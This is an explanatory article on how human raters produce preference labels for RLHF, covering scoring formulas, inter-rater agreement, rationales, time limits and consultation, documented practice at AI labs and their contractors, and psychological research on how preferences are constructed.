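# Rationales, time allowances and consultation in preference annotation for AI

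## How preference labels are made and what can be changed about the rater's task

Preference annotation means comparing answers from an AI model and recording which one is better. Companies that build chatbots use the records to train their models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They need these comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that telling a better answer from a worse one is far easier than writing such a formula, and also easier than writing a good answer.

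The people who make the comparisons are called raters. Some are crowd workers whom a company recruits online, and others are experts such as programmers or lawyers. Each verdict they record is a preference label. In the simplest version of the job, a rater just reads the options and picks one. The company can also ask raters to give a reason for their choice, spend longer on it, or consult another rater before the label is final. These additions all cost money, and their benefit depends on what a label is and how it is used.

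### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot: "Please write a short note to my landlord asking for my deposit back. I moved out on 3 March, and the lease gives him 30 days to return it." The model produces two answers. Answer 1 is a courteous four-paragraph letter that thanks the landlord for the tenancy and asks, in its last lines, for the money "by 2 May, when the 30 days run out". Answer 2 is three dry sentences that ask for the money by 2 April.

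Thirty days from 3 March is 2 April, so Answer 1 gives the landlord an extra month. A rater who reads quickly would plausibly pick Answer 1 for its tone and polish, while one who counts the days would plausibly pick Answer 2. The second rater might still prefer Answer 1, because one wrong date is easier to fix than a cold letter.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 300 participants compared pairs of answers on a blurred screen, using the mouse to uncover the text as they read. Three participants judged each of 1,000 pairs. They tended to skip words near the ends of the answers, especially in the answer they went on to reject, so raters may miss mistakes there. Reading by mouse is slower and less natural than ordinary reading, so the amount people skip may differ on a normal screen. Participants who agreed with each other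 had read about as much of the text as those who disagreed.

The rater usually marks the choice on a scale. Lambert describes a common five-point version, with "much better" at either end and a tie in the middle, and an eight-point version from early RLHF work that has no tie option. Reward-model training often uses only which answer won and discards how strongly the rater preferred it. Each row of the resulting dataset contains the prompt, the "chosen" answer and the "rejected" answer. Zhao (2026), in *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice*, a university lecture, calls this format a de facto standard. "Chosen" means only that the answer beat the one shown beside it, so both may be wrong or both may be fine. If the rater skimmed the deposit letter, the answer with the wrong date is now recorded as "chosen" without the reason for the choice.

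Larger projects collect several labels for each pair and merge them. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset of some 40,000 comparisons, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five raters score each pair independently from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They kept the three scores closest to one another, discarded the pair if those three lay more than two points apart, and rounded their average. Suppose five raters gave the deposit letter −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3. The rule drops the scores of the two raters who counted the days. The other three scores average −1.67, so the merged label is −2, meaning Answer 1 is better.

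Developers then use the rows to train a reward model, typically a language model converted to output a single score for any answer to any prompt. They adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher, or have it write several answers and keep the one with the top score. Raters compare new answers from the updated chatbot and the cycle repeats, so a bias in the labels can carry over from round to round. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the chosen and rejected answers. The labels matter no less in this case, and Zhao notes that their biases become harder to find. Developers also use AI-generated labels. According to Lambert, outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models.

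### From labels to scores

A reward model gives scores, while raters give only choices. The usual bridge between the two is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that adding the same constant to every score therefore changes no probability.

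If 75% of raters prefer Answer 1, then 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = 3/4, where d is the score difference, so e^(−d) = 1/3 and d = ln 3, about 1.10. Training finds this value by adjusting the scores to reduce the average penalty. The penalty for each row is −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), which shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's. With three rows in favour of Answer 1 for every row against it, the average penalty is lowest when the difference is ln 3. Any larger difference raises the penalty on the fourth row by more than it lowers the combined penalty on the other three.

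A change in the rater's task affects the chatbot by changing the share of raters who prefer each answer. If raters who had to explain their choices noticed the date, and only 40% of them still preferred Answer 1, the score difference would fall from 1.10 to ln(0.4/0.6), about −0.41, and the chatbot would be rewarded for the dry letter instead.

The same 75% can arise in different ways. Three raters in four may firmly prefer Answer 1, or every rater may waver and pick it on three days out of four. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) accepts the wavering kind as a weak preference that developers can defensibly train on. It distinguishes this from answers by people who have no view and from choices that follow irrelevant features, such as the order of the answers on the screen. The formula gives 1.10 in all these cases. *On “Preferences” and Preference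 Data*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's textbook, more bluntly challenges the assumptions behind a single score, on the grounds that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, and have several dimensions that the score combines into one.

### Agreement, chance and gold labels

The simplest check on a set of labels is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It flatters raters, because two people who tossed coins would agree half the time. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

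kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Take two raters who agree on 80% of pairs, each of whom picks the first answer half the time. By chance alone they would both pick the first answer on 25% of pairs and both pick the second on another 25%, which makes 50%. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. (Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure on the same scale, suits groups of more than two raters.)

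Kappa is much lower when the labels are lopsided. If both raters picked the first answer 90% of the time, chance agreement would be 82%, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa just below zero. In a check of items from *PairPref* (2026), a test of how chatbots use what they know of a person's preferences, one rater accepted all 200 items and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the items, but kappa was 0 because the first rater accepted everything and so gave no evidence of being able to tell bad items from good ones.

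People usually quote 60 to 75% agreement between raters for preference data. Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, takes this range from three projects of 2019 to 2023. On evenly split labels, it corresponds to a kappa between 0.2 and 0.5. Quan concludes that at least a quarter of such data is noise, but that looks too strong. Even if every pair had one true winner and raters erred independently, they would disagree on 25% of pairs when each was wrong only about 15% of the time. Many pairs may also have no true winner.

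More recent agreement figures vary widely around the old range. De Langis and colleagues took their pairs from an existing dataset, and their participants matched its original labels 59% of the time. In Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), *GDPval*, professionals compared whole pieces of work from their own occupations and agreed 71% of the time. Three doctoral students who judged 300 pairs of Chinese answers for Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), *TaP*, agreed 77 to 80% of the time. Those answers came from a pool of 65 models of very unequal size, so many pairs probably had an obvious winner. Raters choosing the more persuasive of two arguments in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) agreed on 56%, not far above chance. Experts in Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), *MKA*, agreed on 99.8% of their verdicts, but they were marking work as pass or fail on points such as whether a computed value fell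 within a set tolerance, rather than stating preferences.

These numbers cannot be used to tell whether agreement has risen or fallen since 2019, because the tasks and the rules for ties differ. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where people compared research ideas, two raters gave the same verdict 44% of the time and avoided contradicting each other 90% of the time. In the cases that make up the difference, one rater called a tie and the other did not. Among the five raters in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of disagreements were also between a tie and a definite choice, and kappa averaged 0.68 where both raters took a side. Patwardhan and colleagues gave half credit when one expert called a tie and the other did not, so their 71% is not comparable with a rate from a two-way choice. The weighted kappa of 0.89 that Wang and colleagues report for their dataset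 should also be compared with caution, because they computed it after removing the outlying scores and the pairs that divided raters most.

Raters also disagree with themselves. Test-retest agreement is how often a rater gives an item the same label on a later occasion. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, and ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer as before in 68% of the repeated comparisons, with 74% agreement where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that some of the disagreement between two raters would also appear if one person labelled the same items twice.

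Raters can also be checked against gold labels, which are trusted answers used to judge whether a rater's label is right or wrong. Zhao describes managers mixing pairs with known answers in with the ordinary ones to catch raters who are tired or confused. A gold label may be trusted because it can be calculated, as with the date in the deposit letter, or because experts agree on it, in which case the check still depends on agreement.

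### When a label can be wrong

Comparing the two deposit letters raises two questions. The first is which letter gives the right date, and a label on that question is better if it matches the calendar. The second is whether a note to a landlord should be warm or brisk. That question would remain even if the date in Answer 1 were corrected, and raters can't settle it by checking a calendar.

For such questions of taste or value, "better" has to mean something else. It might mean that the rater would give the same label next week, or would stand by it after reflection, or that the tenant who has to send the letter would agree. A label can meet one of these standards and fail another. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each rater could be consistent from week to week, yet their labels would measure different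 things.

Raters may also have had no preference before being asked. Psychologists call a preference constructed when a person forms it while answering, so that it depends partly on how the question is posed. In the textbook example, people judge a medical treatment differently when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% death rate. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable when two answers clearly differ in quality, and less stable when the choice involves harm, political neutrality or emotional support. When they dropped the most inconsistent raters from a dataset on harmful content, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. If raters form preferences during the task, asking for a reason or adding a discussion may change the preference itself, whereas on a factual question it could only help or hinder the rater in finding an existing answer.

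Much of the direct evidence on explanation, time and consultation comes from questions with gold labels, which experimenters like because they can count errors. Developers need human raters most where gold labels are unavailable. In mathematics, as Lambert describes, they can automatically pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. Wang and colleagues give the opposite case of an engaging story, whose pace and creativity no program can verify. A finding from checkable questions applies fairly directly to the date in the deposit letter, but applying it to the letter's tone requires further argument.

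### Three changes to the rater's task

A rationale is the reason a rater gives for a label, and the task designer must decide whether to require one. Wang and colleagues required 10 to 50 words with every choice. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* could add an optional note. Optional notes are weak evidence about the effect of explaining, because the raters who write them and the pairs they write about are unlikely to be typical.

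Whether raters write their reasons before or after choosing also matters. A rater who must write first may notice an error, such as a wrong date, while looking for something to say. Writing afterwards means defending a choice already made, which the rater can change only if the interface allows going back. De Langis and colleagues asked for a reason after each choice and did not let participants go back, so writing the reason could not change the label, although participants who knew the question was coming may have read the responses differently.

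A rationale can be free text, an excerpt that the rater copies from the answer, or a set of scores on fixed criteria. Quan had raters score pieces of writing on five criteria, including readability and logic, before they gave an overall verdict. De Langis and colleagues offered only a short menu ("More Helpful", "More Concise" and so on), which a rater can answer without looking at the text again, whereas copying an excerpt requires returning to it. Fixed criteria direct the rater's attention to the qualities listed, which may not include details such as whether dates are correct.

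The time allowance is the time a rater may spend on a task, as distinct from the time the rater actually takes. Designers can alter it in four ways:

- A cap closes the task after a set period.
- A minimum keeps the submit button locked until a set period has passed.
- A delay puts a gap between reading and answering, or between a first verdict and a final one.
- Freedom from a timer removes the clock and leaves the pace to the rater.

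A minimum time does not make raters read, and removing a time limit may change little if the pay rewards speed. De Langis and colleagues paid $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, so their quickest participants earned the most per hour. Records of time taken are also no substitute for an experiment that varies the time allowed. In the same study, participants who disagreed had read more slowly than those who agreed, at 338 milliseconds a word against 315. This does not show that extra time causes disagreement, because hard pairs probably both slow people down and divide them.

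Consultation is any exchange in which a rater sees or discusses another person's judgment before the label is final. In the simplest form, the rater sees only the other person's label, such as a preference for Answer 2. If the rater also sees a reason ("the date in Answer 1 is a month late"), they can check it. Live discussion lets each rater question the other, but it also lets the more confident or senior one pressure the other. Adjudication happens only after two raters have recorded different labels. Either they talk until they agree on a single label, or a further judge picks one. Quan's project used adjudication. Two raters judged each item, agreed 74% of the time on average, and settled the final ranking by discussion. Merging scores by a rule, as Wang and colleagues did, is not consultation, because no rater learns what another thought. Whatever the form of consultation, nobody can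 tell afterwards which labels changed, or in which direction, unless the project keeps the first, independent ones.

In practice, rationales, extra time and consultation tend to occur together. Writing a 50-word rationale takes time, and discussion takes time and leads raters to give reasons. The professionals in Patwardhan and colleagues' study wrote detailed justifications and spent more than an hour on the average comparison. No second group did only one of these things, so we can't tell how much either contributed to their 71%.

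## What AI laboratories and their contractors ask of raters

The most detailed public descriptions of raters' work at AI companies come from a few research papers that OpenAI and Anthropic published between 2020 and 2022. Most of what outsiders know about later years comes from raters who talked to journalists or answered a union's survey. The papers describe small teams that the researchers could message directly, while the later accounts mostly concern large contracting firms. People with a grievance are also more likely to talk to a reporter, so the differences between the papers and the later accounts don't by themselves show that standards declined.

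### OpenAI's early projects

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, using raters' choices between pairs of summaries. Raters in an earlier project of this kind had liked summaries that its researchers thought poor, so the 2020 team supervised its raters closely to try to prevent a repeat.

The researchers compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few early raters, and then drafted instructions for everyone else. New raters went through paid training, where for some comparisons they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only raters who met minimum standards of speed and of agreement with the researchers' own choices. They paid raters by the hour, not by the comparison. A rater could therefore spend longer on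 a hard pair without losing money, although consistently slow raters risked missing the speed standard.

The website had an optional space for raters to explain their choices. It also required them to write down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the Reddit post and compared the summaries. Stiennon and colleagues found that this exposed ambiguities that a rater who had already read the post might have missed. These notes were not rationales, since they did not justify a choice, but they forced raters to read each summary closely before picking one.

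Raters could also put questions to the researchers in a shared chat room and discuss difficult comparisons there among themselves. The researchers held office hours and occasionally video-called individual raters to discuss disagreements. Between 10 and 20% of each rater's tasks came from a shared pool, so the researchers could show raters where their answers differed from their colleagues'.

On a test set, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the raters matched the researchers about as well as the researchers matched one another. The training aimed for this because the project defined a good summary as one the researchers would judge to be good. These figures don't measure whether the people who wrote the Reddit posts would have agreed.

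The researchers agreed with one another about 95% of the time when they discussed comparisons, and otherwise from 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest. This gap may overstate the benefit of consultation, because two people who have just talked a question through usually reach the same answer, whether or not it is a better one, and the researchers did not pick the discussed comparisons at random. Without any discussion, taking the majority verdict of three raters instead of one rater's label raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. OpenAI still usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not make the reward model more accurate.

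A follow-up project on summarising whole books added a kind of peer review. According to *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second rater often wrote detailed feedback on the first rater's work, and the first could reply. This is closer to the exchange of reasons described above than to a help chat room, since both raters had to look at the same work.

The best-known of the early projects is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 40 contractors were hired for it after a screening test. The rough pass mark was 75% agreement with the researchers' rankings of answers, and candidates also had to show that they could recognise sensitive content. The researchers kept the team small to make communication easier,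 and they again answered questions in a shared chat room.

InstructGPT raters ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Before ranking them, they scored each answer from 1 to 7 and completed yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. Their rationales therefore took the form of fixed criteria. A screenshot of the interface shows a total time of 5 minutes and 39 seconds on the third of eleven pages, so OpenAI tracked time, but the screenshot does not show whether a limit applied.

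The contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time. A second group, whom OpenAI hired from the same vendors without screening, agreed 77% of the time. Choosing people who agreed with researchers evidently did not guarantee that they would agree more with each other, although the two groups may have judged different material. Most training comparisons again had only one rater, this time because of cost.

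Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were training the model partly on their own preferences, because they wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in the chat room. They also changed the instructions during the project. Raters put helpfulness to the user first when producing training labels, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A careful rater could therefore give the same pair opposite labels at different stages and follow the instructions correctly both times.

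### Anthropic's chat data

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a project in which crowd workers talked with a model that offered two replies at every turn. They picked the more helpful and honest reply or, in a separate task, tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They chose which workers to keep by how well they wrote, expecting good writers to be good judges too, and did not filter anyone for agreement. They hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as worthwhile as a smaller one that they had checked more thoroughly.

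Raters used the interface to choose between replies and mark how strong their preference was. It had no counterpart to OpenAI's written interpretations or its checklist. Late in the project, some raters could also rewrite one of the replies, and Anthropic then recorded the edited version as better than the original. An edit reveals more than a label about what the rater thought was wrong, but edits affected less than 10% of the last batch of data.

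Anthropic kept in daily contact with about 30 regular raters over Slack, a workplace chat service, and discussed difficult cases with the whole group as they came up. Its other workers received tasks less regularly.

Anthropic also paid differently from OpenAI. About half the regulars came from Upwork, a freelancing site, where Anthropic could easily pay by the hour. The rest came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, where it paid by the task. The Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80 to 85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week, because they took on more work and their pay rewarded quicker conversations. Anthropic did raise the per-task rate when a slow model made a task take longer.

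Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers agreed only about 63% of the time, which the paper calls poor. Agreement in OpenAI's summarisation project was 77%. If the labels were evenly split, these rates correspond to kappas of 0.26 and 0.54. OpenAI's training and feedback may well have contributed to the gap, but so may other differences between the projects. OpenAI had also dropped raters who disagreed with its researchers, and its raters compared short summaries of a post they could read. Anthropic's workers judged open-ended conversations, on topics they chose, with models that changed during the project.

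The workers could have caught one of their mistakes by checking. Anthropic's longer instructions told them that the model had no internet access and often invented websites, and that they should distrust any link. They still often preferred replies containing links that did not work. Clicking a link takes a few seconds, so this mistake resembles the wrong date in the deposit letter, which a rater can easily catch but has to think of looking for. The researchers had not expected much fact-checking, and they did not test whether asking for a reason would have led to more.

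Anthropic also tried having crowd workers review each other's conversations, but ran into a problem with using agreement to measure quality. As conversations became more sophisticated, choosing between the replies became harder, so workers who raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores. Rewarding agreement would have pushed them towards easy topics.

### Timers and consensus meetings at Google's contractors

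Outside firms do most of Google's rating. In July 2023, Bloomberg reported on the raters of Bard, the chatbot that preceded Gemini. Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, quoted a rater who described people as "scared, stressed, underpaid" and thought the fear hurt both quality and teamwork. Instruction documents set deadlines as short as three minutes for reviewing an answer, according to Business Insider's *Google's ChatGPT rival is trained by workers who are under pressure* (2023). The topics ranged from medication doses to state laws, according to a passage of the Bloomberg report reproduced by the technology site OSnews.

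A rater reading by mouse at the 315 milliseconds a word that de Langis and colleagues recorded would get through about 570 words in three minutes, with no time left to check a dose. Ordinary reading is faster, and three minutes was the shortest deadline in the documents, so many raters presumably had more time. Even so, a rater who had to look something up would struggle.

These raters also had no easy way to ask Google what it wanted. According to TechHQ's *Questionable ethics behind the training of the Google Bard AI?*, Ed Stackhouse, who worked for the contractor Appen and wrote to the US Congress about the conditions, said that the only channel was a "comments" entry on each task. He also said that an automated system flagged raters for taking too long. Google responded that its suppliers, as the employers, decide on hours and tasks.

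The fullest account of more recent practice is Varsha Bansal's September 2025 article in The Guardian. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, whom she quotes, reproduced the text in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Bansal interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that supplies Google with raters. Many of them had been teachers or writers, and some had doctorates. They said the firm started with 25 specialist "super raters" in 2023, expanded to almost 2,000, and had shrunk to roughly 1,500 raters of all kinds by the time of the article.

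One of them, who joined early in 2024, said her timer for each task was cut from 30 minutes to 15 after about six months. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words each, sometimes more. Reading two responses once would take about five minutes at the pace above, leaving ten for everything else. She could confirm a date or two in that time, but probably not every claim in a long answer about medicine. She said the tighter limit made her doubt the quality of her work. The article includes no data on whether her ratings got worse.

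A second rater, Rachael Sawyer, described having dozens of tasks a day, with ten minutes for each. Her job had shifted from checking summaries towards moderating violent and sexual material, so the ten minutes should not be taken as the allowance for comparing two chatbot answers. A third, Rebecca Jackson-Artis, was at first told not to worry about time. Within days her managers were asking why she had spent an hour on a task, and two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". The official time allowance may therefore be a poor guide to how long raters feel free to take.

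GlobalLogic also had raters consult each other, more formally than in a chat room. One worker told Bansal that she saw a prompt with two responses, chose the one that better fitted the guidelines, and rated it for violations. Other raters then received the same case. If there was a difference in their ratings, the raters held a "consensus meeting" to resolve it. In practice, she said, "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli says in the article that working together can improve accuracy, but that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the result.

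This account comes from one anonymous worker and does not establish how often such meetings went wrong. But the arrangement has a weakness even if she is wrong about her colleagues, because two raters who must leave a meeting with matching answers will have a high final agreement rate however they reached those answers. GlobalLogic must have had the raters' first, independent ratings, since it used them to decide who needed to meet, but it is not known whether it kept them. The company declined to comment for the article.

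Google told The Guardian that ratings are one of many aggregated data points for measuring how well its systems work, and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Taken at face value, this means that the raters were evaluating Google's products rather than supplying training data. A hurried label would then not enter a reward model, though it might still affect Google's view of which version of a product is better. The word "directly" leaves open an indirect influence on the models. The worker described choosing between two responses to a prompt, which is the same task that produces preference labels for training, and a rater would have no way of telling what happens to the result.

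The article also cites a report by the news site TechCrunch about a change at Google. In December 2024 the company told contractors working on Gemini that they could no longer skip prompts for lack of expertise. They were to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT had generally told raters to skip what they were not qualified to judge. Google's rule produces more labels, and the note could be valuable if someone reads it. If only the rating is kept, people using the data cannot tell a guess about astrophysics from an expert's opinion.

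### Time pressure at other firms

The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Their report is dated 30 September, according to a press release (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). Respondents worked for 28 vendors, including Telus, GlobalLogic and Scale AI, and did many kinds of work besides comparing answers. The union recruited them through social media and workers' networks, which probably attracted dissatisfied workers, so the percentages cannot be generalised to the industry.

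In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 69% of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for their tasks, and more than half of those said the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. One worker on GlobalLogic's Google projects described fact-checking all day with five minutes per task. A former worker on the rating platform Outlier recalled having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. Such feedback is something like a rationale, and asking raters for reasons without allowing time for them may just produce shorter and vaguer reasons.

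Some of these limits affected pay. A Telus worker said that if a task with a five-minute estimate took ten minutes, only five of them counted. At the survey's median wage of $15 an hour, a rater who takes twice the estimated time earns $7.50 an hour. The Outlier worker said that on some projects, a task that ran past its maximum time expired and paid nothing. Under these rules, raters lose pay if they spend longer than allowed on a difficult comparison, whereas OpenAI's hourly pay in 2020 covered the extra time.

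More than 60% of respondents said they skipped or escalated tasks at least occasionally because the estimated time was too short, and a third said they did so often each week. This could distort the data in a way that would not show up in agreement rates. If raters drop the pairs that need the most thought, the remaining pairs will be easier, and raters will agree more often even though their judgment has not improved.

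Review by a second person did not always help either. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business complained that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their answers. Workers could appeal, but managers tended to recommend doing more tasks to raise their average instead. In this account, a disagreement mostly lowered the worker's score, whereas Stiennon and colleagues used disagreements to explain to raters what they had missed.

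### Written reasons, and who writes them

Scores on fixed criteria seem to be common in current rating work. A worker on Outlier told Nieman Lab that she reviews real, anonymised chats in 30-minute blocks and rates the model's responses against a rubric. For a cover letter, she checks that it uses the experience in the job description and that the grammar and tone are right. A rater writing for The Spinoff, a New Zealand magazine, in October 2025 described long guides on rating responses for accuracy, instruction following, writing style and safety, along with Slack channels to join. Neither account covers what the AI companies did with the separate scores.

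OpenAI's contractors also write comments. In September 2026 the technology site 404 Media reported that hundreds of contractors on Project Lily read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and critique the responses. A week later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that firms working for OpenAI had dismissed several contractors for using AI to do their work. Cox based the story on internal documents and on three contractors, two of whom worked for the recruiting firm Mercor. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught. Mercor confirmed that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it finds doing so.

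It is unclear whether these contractors used AI to write explanations for their preference labels. Reviewers look for signs such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. The first two appear only in written text, so at least some of the suspect work was prose. It could have been critiques of ChatGPT's responses or model answers that the contractors were supposed to write themselves.

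The distinction affects the value of a rationale, because a rater who pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies out its reasons has not had to think of any. The label may then also be the chatbot's opinion, even though the dataset records it as a human one. The firms evidently worry about reviewers doing this as well as raters, because one of the documents that Cox obtained bars reviewers from using AI to review work or write feedback or comments. It also forbids them to tell raters why they suspect AI use, in case the raters learn to hide it. This is understandable, but it makes communication between reviewers and raters less open than it was in OpenAI's book project.

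A bare label, though, is easy to fake without AI. A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. A written reason would at least have given a reviewer something to question.

Some projects are designed to collect more than a quick verdict. OpenAI's *GDPval* used long expert comparisons with written justifications. When OpenAI gathered public views in 2025 on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, it asked participants for reasons as well as rankings. Meta's Community Alignment dataset, also from 2025, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference data include explanations in the raters' own words. Companies can therefore collect reasons at some scale when they want them. However, all four projects were built for publication, and GDPval was a test of models' abilities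 rather than a source of training labels, so they are weak evidence of what raters ordinarily do.

### What the companies do not disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not known to have published accounts of the raters behind their current models as detailed as the papers of 2020 to 2022. Outsiders do not know what share of preference labels comes with a written reason, or whether the reason is used in training after a reviewer reads it. The companies do not publish the time allowances for different kinds of task. Workers have given figures of three, five, ten and fifteen minutes, but these come from different firms, years and jobs, so they cannot show what the allowances are for each kind of task.

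They also do not report how often raters change a label after a discussion, or whether the reward model is trained on the first label or the agreed one. OpenAI's raters discussed difficult comparisons in a chat room in 2020, and Anthropic's did so on Slack in 2022, but neither company reported how many labels changed as a result.

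## Three views of what extra effort does to a judgment

OpenAI's summarisation team supervised its raters closely, while Anthropic's chat team chose to collect a large dataset with lighter checks. Researchers were debating this kind of choice long before companies used raters to train chatbots. Some think that extra effort mainly removes mistakes. Others, many of them psychologists, think that it changes what people prefer, so that a label partly reflects how the company asked for it. A third group would rather spend the money on more raters and record where those raters disagree.

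### Effort removes mistakes

The case for extra effort starts with the incentive to rush. A worker paid a fixed sum per task earns more per hour by answering quickly, and on a matter of opinion it is hard to prove that a quick answer is careless. In *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008) paid workers on Amazon's marketplace 5 cents to rate a Wikipedia article from 1 to 7 and describe how to improve it. At that rate, a worker who takes 30 seconds per task earns $6 an hour, compared with 75 cents for one who takes four minutes. Of the 210 comments, 49% were useless, such as "None" or one sentence pasted under every article. Workers finished 64 of the ratings in under a minute, probably too little time to read the article.

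They responded by making a believable fake answer take as much work as an honest one. In a second experiment, workers had to count the article's references, images and sections and supply four to six keywords before rating it. These tasks made them look at the article closely enough to rate it honestly. Useless responses fell to 2.5%, and the median time rose from a minute and a half to just over four minutes. The ratings' correlation with those of experienced Wikipedia administrators also rose, from 0.50 to 0.66.

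The fall in useless responses is too large to be luck, but the correlations are based on only 14 articles and could easily differ that much by chance. It is also unclear whether the new questions made anyone think harder. Eight people produced 73% of the suspect responses in the first experiment, so the second may have done better mainly by discouraging such people from taking part. The first experiment also required a written comment, so making raters write something is evidently not enough.

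McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, in *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), noted that a worker can answer questions like these correctly, such as by counting the images, and then guess the rating. They preferred to ask for a reason tied to the judgment itself. Their workers judged whether a web page was relevant to a search and, in one version of the task, copied out two or three sentences from the page in support. The researchers expected that inventing a plausible reason for a random answer would take at least as much work as answering honestly. They also expected cheating to feel riskier, because a reviewer can check an excerpt quickly, and honest workers to think more carefully, because they had to find a reason. If so, a company could get better labels without reading the reasons. In their experiment, single labels with a rationale were more accurate than those without one.

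Most of this argument concerns people who would otherwise cheat. OpenAI's raters in 2020 were paid by the hour and had less to gain by rushing, so rationales would have helped mainly by making them think. The point about extra effort is also weaker now that a rater can get a plausible reason from a chatbot in seconds.

The same reasoning applies to time and consultation. With a few more minutes, a rater might count the days in the deposit letter, and a colleague who had counted them could point out the wrong date. In one version of McDonnell and colleagues' task, a second worker reviewed the first one's label. In one example, the first worker had marked a page "Definitely Not Relevant" to someone hoping to adopt a dog, but had quoted a passage about dogs that needed new homes. The reviewer saw from the quotation that the label was probably a slip.

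All this assumes that a judgment can be mistaken. These workers judged whether a page was on topic, and the researchers could check their answers against gold labels. A rater's reason for preferring the warmer version of the deposit letter can show that the rater read both versions, but not that the preference was right.

### Effort changes the preference

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) begins with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic, a psychologist, concludes from two decades of experiments that preferences are often like the third umpire's calls, and that people mostly construct them when a choice is complex or unfamiliar.

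The evidence comes from asking for the same preference in two ways. To find the heavier of two stones, you can put them on opposite sides of a balance or weigh each one separately, and you will get the same order. Economists assumed that preferences behave likewise, a principle called procedure invariance. In a Las Vegas casino, Slovic and his colleague Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets such as these:

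- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5

Both bets are worth nine chips on average. People split about evenly when choosing between them, but when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

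Slovic explains that because a price is a sum of money, people pricing a bet start from the money they could win and adjust downwards too little. When choosing between bets, they attend more to the chance of winning. Several economists suspected a flaw in the experiments and repeated them with stronger incentives, but the reversals mostly persisted. They disappeared only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Raters who get regular feedback may therefore be more consistent than casino visitors, although they may learn to apply the preferences of whoever gives the feedback.

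People also favour options that are easy to defend when they have to choose. When people chose between two road-safety programmes, 67% took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the costlier programme.

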